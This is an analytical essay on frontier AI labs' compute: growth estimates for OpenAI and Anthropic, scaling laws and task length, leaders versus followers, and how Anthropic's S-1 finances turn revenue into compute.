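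Epoch AI has estimated OpenAI's compute both ways, and the growth rates differ. By spending, OpenAI had 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million at the end of 2025, so its compute grew only 3.2 times. If we also use spending for Anthropic and assume it had 42% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, in line with their bills, it would have had about 690,000 H100e. By this method, the two labs' combined share of all compute sold rises from about 11% to about 12%.

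The power figures seem more reliable than estimates from spending because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at each year-end. Estimating capacity from a yearly bill means converting the bill into a rate of spending on a particular day, then dividing by a price that nobody outside the company knows exactly. The 690,000 for Anthropic also looks too low, since the two Amazon campuses could account for nearly all of it. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share therefore probably rose in 2025, but the evidence isn't precise enough to support the specific increase from 9% to 15%.

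The other three labs provide little evidence about whether the largest labs' share is growing. SpaceXAI's compute tripled in 2025, as did the world's, so its share stayed about the same. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab grew by factors of 3.8 and 4, but mainly because Google's and Meta's total fleets grew. Google didn't disclose how it divided its compute in 2024, so Epoch AI applied its 2025 assumption to 2024 and widened the range. These estimates therefore wouldn't show a large change in DeepMind's share of Google's chips during the year.

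### What the growth in spending adds

Spending figures are more recent than the compute estimates. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) finds that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. Its bill of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to almost $40 billion a year.

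Both labs' spending has been growing faster than the computing power of new chips, which grows about 2.5 times a year. Hyperscaler capex is growing more slowly than either. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) gives the highest recent figure for capex growth, with the five companies spending 118% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, or 2.2 times as much. Fitzgerald's tally for four of the companies showed growth of 84%.

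The fourfold rate is only an average over a few years of data, though. Anthropic's bill grew nearly sixfold in 2024 and 2.7 times in 2025, according to the press figures Epoch AI uses. In the first nine months of 2026, it was 4.3 times as large as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), an article on the company's filing for its share offering. OpenAI's bill grew 2.4 times in 2025, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, and should triple in 2026 if the company spends the planned $50 billion. These rates vary more from year to year than the two labs' average rates differ from each other.

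In May 2026 Epoch AI warned that it didn't have enough evidence for stable trendlines in the labs' compute. Two more quarters of spending data change that only slightly, but they make it hard to dismiss the labs' faster growth as peculiar to 2025. They also show Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, which spent 2.7 times as much as Anthropic in 2024 and 2.4 times as much in 2025, so some of Anthropic's growth is a shift in the balance between the two labs.

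Another problem is that spending and compute can grow at quite different rates. In 2025 OpenAI's compute grew much faster than its bill because newer chips provided more compute per dollar of rent. In 2026 the hourly rent for a typical AI chip had risen by about 30% by May, and labs that need capacity at short notice pay a lot more than those that booked early. Anthropic usually books 12 to 18 months ahead, but according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), demand exceeded what it had booked, so it bought the $5 billion of short-term compute. If the whole $5 billion fell in the third quarter, it was about half of that quarter's bill of nearly $10 billion. If the short-term price was also twice the usual one, the whole bill bought only as much compute as about $7.5 billion would have bought at the usual price.

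A deal between SpaceX and Google suggests how far prices can rise. From October 2026, Google pays $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI estimates are equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. This is roughly $4.50 per H100e per hour, more than twice the $1.95 that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was paying at the end of 2024. A budget of $1 billion a year rents about 59,000 H100e at $1.95 an hour, but only about 25,000 at $4.50. If a lab had to buy most of its new capacity at such prices, quadrupling its spending could therefore increase its compute by much less than fourfold.

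### Why the share of spending looks so small

OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, and Anthropic is currently spending at a rate of $40 billion a year. Together, that is about 9% of the roughly $1 trillion in total AI capex, but Dylan Patel says the two labs are getting about 30% of the compute added in 2026. The 9% figure is much lower mainly because it compares a year's rent with the cost of building capacity.

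A like-for-like comparison uses the cost of building the capacity that the labs are adding. Patel says that each lab had about 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026, Anthropic slightly less, and that each will have more than 5 at the end of the year. Together they are adding a bit over 6 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis estimates that each gigawatt costs roughly $50 billion to build, so the owners of the data centres have to invest about $300 billion, which is 30% of $1 trillion.

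The 9% is also misleading because the labs' rent covers their whole fleets, including the capacity they had when the year began, while capex covers only new capacity. This makes the labs' share look too large, but the effect is smaller than that of comparing rent with a purchase price. Some of the capex is for sites that won't open until 2027 or later, so even the 30% we get from dividing $300 billion by $1 trillion is only approximate.

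Patel's numbers don't quite fit together. In the same interview he supposes that the world adds 30 gigawatts in 2026. If so, 6 gigawatts would be 20% of the total, and the labs would need to add about 9 to reach 30%. "Above 5" could mean that each lab ends the year with around 6.5 gigawatts, or the 30 gigawatts may have been an illustrative round number. OpenAI's estimate for Anthropic in its memo was lower, at 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026, but the memo came before Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1.

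We can also check the 30% in H100e. In May, Epoch AI expected the two labs' compute to grow about fourfold again in 2026. They had 2.9 million H100e at the start of the year, so they would add about 8.8 million. If the world's additions grow 2.5 times, to about 33 million, the labs' share of additions would be about 27%. This is close to Patel's figure but may not be fully independent of it, because Epoch AI's expectation rests partly on forecasts by unnamed third parties, which could include SemiAnalysis.

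By the same method, OpenAI and Anthropic took about 18% of the compute added in 2025, so an increase to 27 or 30% within a year would be large. But the 2025 figure depends on OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity, and the 2026 figures are forecasts of what the labs will have running at the end of the year.

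## What additional compute buys in model capability

More chips help a lab only if they make its models better or let it run more of them. Researchers know most about one part of this, how language models improve with more training compute. They measure the improvement as a drop in loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen.

### Scaling laws

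Studies in 2017 and 2019 found that loss falls as a power law when developers scale up training. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues fitted it to model size and training data together. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They arrived at what became the standard formula:

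L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, and α and β determine how fast it shrinks.

Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute, C, has to trade a larger model (N) against more data (D). According to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), the best split makes N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting both into the loss formula makes the reducible loss proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

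Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates of α = 0.339 and β = 0.285 give a compute exponent of 0.155. Quadrupling compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 4^−0.155, or 0.81, a 19% cut. The next quadrupling cuts the remaining reducible loss by 19%.

Those estimates contained an error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, and got a different fit. The original team later confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected α and β are 0.348 and 0.366, which raise the compute exponent to 0.178 and the cut to 22%. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same formula to two newer sets of training runs, and its values imply exponents of about 0.13 and 0.16, or cuts of 16% and 20%. So 19% is a reasonable middle value.

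The improvement is tiny as a share of the total loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.974, of which only 0.157 is reducible. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens would quadruple the compute and reduce the loss to 1.940, a drop of less than 2%.

The formula may also be wrong. It treats the effects of model size and data as independent, but Videau and colleagues found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate effects combined. They raised the sum of the two reducible terms to a further power, which cut the average prediction error on the largest runs in one of their datasets from 5.2% to 0.7%. In their version, a quadrupling cuts the reducible loss by only 10 to 14%, but more of the loss counts as reducible, so the percentages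 from the two formulas aren't directly comparable.

Long extrapolations are much less certain than these figures suggest. For each of four published sets of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for versions of the standard formula that fit at least as well as the one the usual procedure picks. When they extended these versions to 300 times the compute of the largest run in the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. A lab that quadruples its training compute every year would reach a 300-fold increase in about four years.

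### Why small gains in loss can mean much longer tasks

Customers pay for finished tasks, and the loss doesn't directly show which tasks a model can finish. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to connect the two. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the mistakes are independent, the model finishes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. The longest task it can finish with probability q has about −ln(q)/ε steps. With a 1% error rate, the model finishes a 69-step task about half the time. Halving the error rate doubles that length to about 138 steps.

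The table assumes that the error rate starts at 1% and falls in proportion to the reducible loss, with a compute exponent of 0.155.

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Longest task finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 69 steps |
| 4 | 81 | 86 steps |
| 16 | 65 | 106 steps |
| 64 | 53 | 132 steps |

Each quadrupling of compute reduces loss by less than the one before, but adds more steps to the length of task the model can complete. Both columns describe the same model, so diminishing returns in loss and growing task lengths can both hold.

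The value of an improvement can be even more uneven if a customer needs a minimum level of reliability. A model with a 1% error rate per step completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time. A customer who needs 99% has no use for the model until its error rate falls to about 0.1%. The developer could cut the rate to 0.2% and earn nothing from this customer, then win the whole contract by cutting it to 0.1%. If models are only slightly too unreliable for many valuable tasks, revenue can grow faster than capability for a while. But we can't tell from a scaling law how many such tasks there are.

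This simple model explains why task length can grow exponentially, but not why it has grown so quickly. In the table, quadrupling compute increases task length by only 24%, and doubling task length takes about 90 times the compute. The organisation METR measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Fogelson and colleagues use its early results, in which that length doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. They estimate that frontier training compute grows about 4.1-fold a year and that better algorithms are worth another factor of 2.8. Even with both, the model predicts that task length grows by less than 50% a year.

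Most of the observed growth must therefore come from factors the model leaves out. For example, real AI systems can correct their mistakes, and developers now train them on the tasks themselves as well as on text. We can't use the compute exponent for loss to predict the increase in the length of tasks that a lab's next model can complete.

### When smaller developers catch up

A lab can't earn much from a capability for long if others soon get it for less. Fogelson and colleagues compare a leading developer, which triples its investment in training compute every year, with a smaller one that spends the same amount each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves by a factor of 1.36 a year and algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8. Effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by these efficiency gains, grows by a factor of about 11.4 a year for the leader and 3.8 for the smaller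 developer.

The leader's advantage in compute triples every year, but its advantage in performance doesn't always grow. If a performance measure has a limit, both developers approach it and the gap between them eventually closes. This is true of loss, scores on a fixed benchmark, and a chess program's win rate against people. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so running a chess program in a data centre gives it no further advantage against people.

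If a measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log(log C). This is because the logarithm of each developer's compute grows by a constant amount a year, so the ratio of the two logarithms settles at a constant, and taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a constant difference. Task length and the number of nines of reliability (90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on) both grow much faster than log(log C), so the leader stays ahead permanently on these measures.

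In the paper's example, two developers are level when GPT-4 comes out in March 2023, and task length at the frontier then doubles every seven months. The example's assumptions give the following results.

| | Leader | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tasks finished after 5 years | 96% | 69% |
| One-hour tasks finished after 10 years | 99.97% | 97% |
| Task length finished half the time after 5 years | 37 hours | 2.6 hours |
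| Task length finished half the time after 10 years | about 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

These curves are stylised and aren't meant as forecasts, but they show how two reasonable measures of the same models can lead to opposite conclusions. An engineer who checks an AI system's code every few hours will eventually have little reason to pay for the leader's model, while one who wants to hand over the longest possible project will always prefer it.

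This limits the argument for compounding returns but doesn't refute it. The labs' advantage lasts if enough customers keep wanting models to handle longer tasks or work more reliably. Even when the gap must eventually close, it widens first and may take years to close. In a winner-takes-all contest, such as trading against another firm's model, a tiny lead may be worth a lot.

The model also assumes that algorithmic improvements reach everyone, which favors the smaller developer. A leading lab can keep its methods secret, and some improvements work better at larger scale. On the other hand, the leader's investment can keep tripling only if its revenue supports it.

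### Most of a lab's compute doesn't train the final model

The C in a scaling law is the compute used in one training run, so a lab with four times as many chips doesn't necessarily use four times the compute to train a model. Dylan Patel says that Anthropic's Mythos used under 200 megawatts for about two months of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Anthropic had just under 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026, and two months at 200 megawatts is less than 2% of what 2 gigawatts can provide in a year. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks, needed even less power at any one site, although its total compute may have been higher.

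Dylan Patel says a lab uses 50% of its compute for research, 10% for developing the models it releases and 40% for inference. The research half includes tests of new model designs, mixtures of training data and training settings. Labs don't put all their chips into one training run because the chips are in different places, coordinating them is hard, and generating more attempts during reinforcement learning doesn't always improve the model. He expects training to take a larger share as AI systems take over more of the research.

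Independent evidence indicates that final training runs take only a small part of the total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final runs of released models. They found shares of 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Development has a similar share in Dylan Patel's figures, at 17% (10 of the 60 percentage points outside inference).

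These percentages are rough because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of each training run from its number of operations, the rental price of chips and how fully the developer used them. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training total, and excluding its whole family of video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

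A lab that gets more compute therefore mostly uses it for experiments and inference. Useful experiments reduce the compute the lab needs to reach a given capability. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency, and a scaling law fitted to one fixed training method doesn't capture it. We can't use the 19% figure to estimate the return on a lab's next gigawatt, since most of that gigawatt won't go into the training run the figure applies to.

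### How fast the AI workforce grows

Dwarkesh Patel claims that the number of AI workers of a given ability that a lab could run grows tenfold a year, partly because of algorithmic efficiency as well. He says that frontier compute grows 4 to 5 times a year, while the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give growth of 12 to 15 times a year, which he rounds down to ten. At that rate, he says, OpenAI would go from about 10 million AI workers in 2026 to a billion two years later.

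His range for compute fits OpenAI's recent past, since its compute grew 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, or 4.1 times a year. The range may be too high for the next two years. OpenAI's internal forecast might imply that it will have 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027. Epoch AI calculates that its power capacity would then have grown 2.5 times a year, down from 3. Newer chips have been providing about a third more compute per megawatt each year, so OpenAI's compute would grow about 3.4 times a year.

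Algorithmic efficiency is harder to estimate. Fogelson and colleagues take their factor of 2.8 from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and Dwarkesh Patel's figure of 3 is close to it. The table also includes 2 and 5 as assumed low and high values.

| Growth in compute | Efficiency ×2 | ×2.8 | ×3 | ×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×3.4 | 6.8 | 9.5 | 10.2 | 17 |
| ×4 | 8 | 11.2 | 12 | 20 |
| ×5 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 25 |

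Tenfold growth is near the lower end of the table, and the differences compound. After two years, the lowest figure gives 46 times as many workers and the highest gives 625 times as many.

All these figures assume that the compute needed to run a model falls as fast as the compute needed to train it. But the 2.8 multiplier applies to training, and the size of the workforce depends on inference. The compute needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, which grows only with about the square root of training compute when a developer divides that compute optimally between model size and training data. If a given capability needs a third of the training compute, the model that provides it can therefore be about 1.75 times smaller and use 1.75 times less compute per token. With compute growing 4 to 5 times a year, the workforce would then grow only 7 to 9 times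 a year. Developers can do better by training a small model on more data than the optimal split calls for, or by finding more efficient ways to run it.

The calculation also assumes that the share of compute available for running models stays constant, and that a worker uses the same number of tokens for the same job. If newer models reason for longer to reach their results, each worker needs more compute. New chips may counteract this, since Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents had grown faster than compute overall.

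Finally, the claim assumes that the models' ability stays the same. A lab that uses its additional compute to run larger and better models won't have ten times as many of the best ones. Dwarkesh Patel himself says the growth doesn't matter very much yet, because the models aren't good enough to do whole jobs.

### Whether more compute has meant a large lead

Chinese labs provide a partial test of how much compute matters. Dylan Patel says ByteDance's Seed team has significantly more than the other leading ones, which have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each. OpenAI had 10 to 20 times that amount at the start of 2026 and should have at least 25 to 50 times that amount at the end of the year. Patel thinks the difference in compute "doesn't matter that much" for now, although the Chinese models should be far behind if capability closely followed compute.

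Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) for cyber tasks in October 2026, and that it scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A year before, Epoch AI had put the average lag of open-weight models at around three months, but that figure covered general capabilities, so the two figures don't show that the lag has doubled.

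In the model from *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, the leader's effective training compute grows by a factor of 11.4 a year. At that rate, a lag of six to seven months means a gap of only 3.4 to 4.1 times in effective compute, much smaller than the difference between the fleets. A developer that had kept its budget fixed since GPT-4 would be about 19 months behind by October 2026. The Chinese labs have done much better than that, presumably because their budgets have grown and they learn from the leaders.

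The size of training runs helps explain this. A lab with 200 megawatts of comparable chips could match the pre-training of Mythos by using all of them for two months. It wouldn't have enough compute for the leaders' experiments, but it may not need to repeat them. Denain and Wu note that followers can read published research, train on the output of leading models, or learn that something is possible. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models.

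If followers save on experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research and development compute on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. Denain and Wu don't draw a firm conclusion because they have only three companies and the error ranges are wide. Z.ai now has the leading open-weight cyber model, even though OpenAI's research and development compute cost about 23 times as much as Z.ai's in the periods compared.

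Even a six-month lead can be valuable. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months, a lab six to seven months behind has models that can handle tasks only about half as long as the leader's models can. Even if the lag stays constant, the gap in task length, measured in hours of work, keeps growing.

Comparisons of released models may also understate the leaders' advantage. In August 2026 Dylan Patel said that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models, partly for safety reasons. If a lab's internal model is six months ahead of its public one, a competitor six to seven months behind the public model is about a year behind the internal one.

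## How revenue is turned into more compute

Better models help a lab buy more compute only if customers pay for them and enough of the money is left after other costs. Outsiders can follow this money most closely at Anthropic. On 26 October 2026 it published its S-1, the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the American public. It added third-quarter results on 2 November and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

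### Ordering compute before the revenue exists

Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so between late 2024 and mid-2025 it ordered much of the compute it used in spring 2026. It was a far smaller business then, with revenue of $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025.

Anthropic pays for this capacity as suppliers deliver it. The S-1 says the compute base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", so when demand jumped, revenue rose much faster than compute costs. According to Tom's Hardware, this is how the company explains the rise in its revenue per dollar of compute from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

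A lab that underestimates how much compute it will need loses sales or has to buy more at short notice. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* estimates that Anthropic added $6 billion of annual recurring revenue in February 2026, and would have added more with more compute. A lab that overestimates its needs pays for capacity it can't use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2026 that the company could go bankrupt if growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*.

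Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion by the time of the November amendment. Including leases, the total was $895.4 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, earlier press totals were lower, with Reuters reporting at least $518 billion from a confidential draft and MarketWatch counting up to $807 billion in the October version. The $895.4 billion excludes $125 to $150 billion of Google chips and more than $20 billion of AMD hardware because those deals have no fixed dollar commitment, as Hindustan Times explains.

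Some of these commitments bind Anthropic more than others. It owes Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity. But from early 2027 it can leave, with 90 days' notice, its contract with SpaceXAI, which is worth up to $120.5 billion.

### Who gets the compute

Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it allocates them, but its accounts show roughly where the cost goes. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at most 7% to free users, leaving at least 66% for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A year earlier, at least 52% went to those internal uses and up to 44% to paying customers.

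Dylan Patel's split of 60% for research and development and 40% for inference matches the press figures Epoch AI used for Anthropic in 2025, which were $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic's research share had risen above 60%.

The share of Anthropic's compute bill that went to serving customers shrank. Revenue grew 14-fold in a year, while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold, so each dollar spent on serving them brought in $6.84, up from $1.14. Some of this gain came from running the models more efficiently. But Anthropic also had too few chips to meet demand, which kept its serving costs lower than they would otherwise have been.

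### Revenue per megawatt

Anthropic's revenue is $50 million a year per megawatt, against a cost of $10 to $15 million. Dylan Patel sums this up as spending $10 on inference and getting $50 back, and he says the lab can then put all of the profit into training.

The S-1 doesn't give capacity in megawatts, so a comparison has to start from dollars. The estimates below are based on Anthropic's first-half accounts and assume it pays the usual $10 to $15 million per megawatt.

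| What the calculation counts | Revenue per dollar of compute | Yearly revenue per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| All revenue, compute for paying customers | $6.84 | $68–103 million |
| Revenue after partner fees and marketing, compute for paying and free users | $4.33 | $43–65 million |
| All revenue, all compute | $1.82 | $18–27 million |

Patel's $50 million fits the middle row best. It is too low for the first row and much too high for the last, so it must refer only to capacity that serves users. He also gives different figures in the same interview, saying that Anthropic makes over $60 billion per gigawatt ($60 million per megawatt) and later that the labs generate $30 to $40 million per megawatt.

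The last row is more useful for judging whether a lab can pay for its own growth. Customers have to pay for the research compute too, because it brings in no revenue of its own until it leads to a better product.

### What is left to spend on more compute

A lab also has to pay for staff, marketing and sales partners. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee. Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and partners, and its total costs other than compute were just under half of its revenue.

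Suppose a lab spends everything that remains on compute, and call the time from one purchase to the next a turn. The amount of compute it can then buy, compared with the turn before, is:

growth per turn = (revenue − non-compute costs) / compute cost

At a ratio of 1, the lab can pay for the same amount of compute again but can't expand. The ratio for the first half of 2026 was 0.92, because Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million. Each dollar of serving compute returned almost $7, but the return falls to $1.82 per dollar when we count all the compute, and to $0.92 when we also subtract the other costs.

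The half-year average doesn't show the big change between the quarters. The table's second-quarter compute cost is revenue divided by the $2.08 ratio. The third-quarter cost is what remains of the $18.8 billion nine-month total in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* after subtracting the first two quarters.

| Period | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue per compute dollar | Operating result | Growth per turn |
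|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $0.50 | −$2.14 billion | 0.08 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $1.40 | −$1.67 billion | 0.51 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $2.08 | $0.97 billion | 1.18 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 | −$0.57 billion | 0.94 |

It was only in the second quarter that Anthropic earned enough to cover all its costs and expand. After non-compute costs of about $5 billion, it had $6.5 billion left, 1.18 times its compute bill.

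How much growth this allows in a year depends on how long a turn takes. The next table applies the 1.18 to turns of different lengths and shows how much outside capital the lab would need to quadruple its compute spending each year, which is roughly Anthropic's recent average growth rate.

| Length of a turn | Yearly growth from revenue alone | Growth per turn needed to quadruple in a year | Part of the next bill that outside capital must cover |
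|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 times | 1.4 times | 17% |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 41% |
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 4 times | 71% |
| 18 months | 1.1 times | 8 times | 85% |

Anthropic mostly pays rent on capacity as it arrives, not when it orders it, and by then the capacity can be earning money. For working out how much growth its earnings can pay for, a turn of about three months, or even less, is therefore more realistic than the 12 to 18 months between ordering capacity and receiving it. With a turn that long, Anthropic's own earnings would have paid for almost none of its growth.

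In the third quarter, for example, Anthropic had $6.5 billion left from the second and a compute bill of $9.9 billion. New revenue earned that quarter covered nearly all of the $3.3 billion shortfall.

The result also depends on how employees' pay is counted. Anthropic's adjusted operating income, which leaves out pay in shares, among other things, was $2.2 billion in the second quarter and $2.5 billion in the third, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. These figures give growth per turn of about 1.4 and then 1.25. With three-month turns, 1.4 compounds to 3.8-fold a year, close to the fourfold average, so in its best quarter Anthropic could nearly have paid for its own expansion in cash. But existing shareholders bear the cost of pay in shares as their stakes shrink, which makes it another form of outside capital.

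### Why the return fell in the third quarter

Revenue per compute dollar fell because revenue grew 47% over the quarter while compute spending grew 77%. Anthropic attributes its operating loss mainly to the $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute.

The higher price could by itself explain the lower ratio. To keep the ratio at $2.08, Anthropic would have needed a compute bill of $8.15 billion, $1.7 billion less than it paid. If all of the $5 billion fell in the third quarter, a price about 50% above the usual one would account for the whole difference. A premium of 50% is quite believable, since Patel says SpaceX sold capacity for $25 to $40 million per megawatt when the usual price was $10 to $15 million. If the short-term price was double the usual one, Anthropic would have earned about $2.30 per dollar of compute at normal prices, more than in the second quarter.

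The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic may also have bought some short-term compute in the second quarter. Digitec guesses in *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* that temporary discounts from SpaceX ran out, which would also be a price effect.

Using a larger share of compute for research could also have lowered the ratio. If each dollar of serving compute kept bringing in as much revenue, a drop in the customers' share of compute from 30% to 25% would be enough to explain the fall. Anthropic says it bought the extra capacity because customers wanted more than it could supply, so a large shift to research is a less likely explanation. But the chips are all in one pool, so Anthropic could have given the new ones to customers while moving others to research.

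Other explanations concern revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggests that Anthropic had a poor quarter because people disliked several of its models and rivals had improved. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Understanding AI raises the more worrying possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is close to saturation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* points to Anthropic's efforts to stop other developers from training models on Claude's output, since those developers were paying customers. The amended filing doesn't disclose how much revenue Anthropic lost this way.

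These could explain why revenue growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter, but they don't explain why the compute bill grew 77%. If demand had been falling, Anthropic would also have had little reason to pay extra for capacity at short notice. Anthropic also cut its prices, but only in September, too late to affect most of the quarter.

The price of short-term compute therefore seems to be the main reason the ratio fell. The operating loss also reflects a non-cash charge of $2 billion for matching donations, which the headline of Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, leaves out. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

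Anthropic's results bear on the idea that returns on compute increase with scale. Its revenue per dollar of compute reached $2.08 when demand surged and its compute bill was largely fixed. In the third quarter, it spent $4.3 billion more on compute than in the second and earned $5.4 billion more revenue, or $1.26 for each additional dollar, down from more than $3 the quarter before. Its adjusted operating income rose by only $0.3 billion that quarter, after rising by $2.8 billion in the second. The company expects to use even more short-term compute soon, so revenue per dollar of compute may not recover quickly.

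### What outside capital does

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of September 2026 and still had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so investors' money has paid for little of its compute so far. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, though NDTV Profit reports that some of this came from the timing of payments by customers and to suppliers. Anthropic also earned over $1 billion in interest on its cash, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

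Other companies put up most of the capital for the data centres and chips that Anthropic rents. A large cash reserve helps persuade them that Anthropic will be able to pay. It also gives Anthropic time to recover if it has ordered too much compute.

The share offering made this reserve much larger. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83 each, which comes to a little over $79 billion before fees. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). All of these companies make or supply the chips and capacity that Anthropic uses, so some of their investment will come back to them as sales. This makes it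 hard to treat their investment as independent evidence that the compute will pay for itself. The public offering is better evidence because most of its buyers don't sell chips.

Anthropic can easily meet the $69.8 billion that falls due in the year after September 2026, but later payments will be harder to meet. About $447.5 billion of the commitments fall due by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027. If non-compute costs continue to take 45% of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $210 billion in annual revenue to make those payments, about three times its current rate of $68 billion.

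At its third-quarter growth rate, Anthropic's revenue would reach $210 billion a year by the middle of 2027. At 20% a quarter, it would get there in the first half of 2028, and at 10%, in the second half of 2029. So Anthropic can meet these commitments even if growth slows a lot, as long as its reserves last until revenue catches up. But quadrupling compute every year would require many more contracts than it has signed, and revenue would have to rise with them.

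The risk is greater because Anthropic's contracts with suppliers run for years, while many of its customers can cut their spending whenever they like. About 80% of its first-half revenue was usage-based, and its five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue.

### Moving compute from customers to research

Dylan Patel expects the labs to use a shrinking share of their compute to serve customers, a view he admits is "very non-consensus". He argues that a lab using 40% of its compute for customers, at revenue of $30 to $40 million per megawatt, doesn't need to keep that share once revenue reaches $60 or $70 million per megawatt. He thinks executives and boards will prefer to put the compute into research rather than pay the extra profit to shareholders, because better models promise more revenue later. In his view, the only reason to serve so many customers is to pay for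 a larger research fleet.

With his figures, a lab that earns $35 million per megawatt on the 40% of its capacity that serves customers averages $14 million per megawatt across its whole fleet. If serving customers earns $65 million per megawatt instead, the lab can keep the same average with only 22% of its capacity. The share left for research and other uses rises from 60% to 78%, and the lab doesn't have to shrink.

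But the lab can't use the same higher return both to buy more compute and to free up compute for research. If it keeps 40% of its fleet for customers, it earns $26 million per megawatt of the whole fleet and can buy much more compute. If it cuts that share to 22%, its revenue per megawatt doesn't rise. A lab that fully follows Patel's strategy gives up faster growth in compute to do more research now, and it comes out ahead only if the research pays off.

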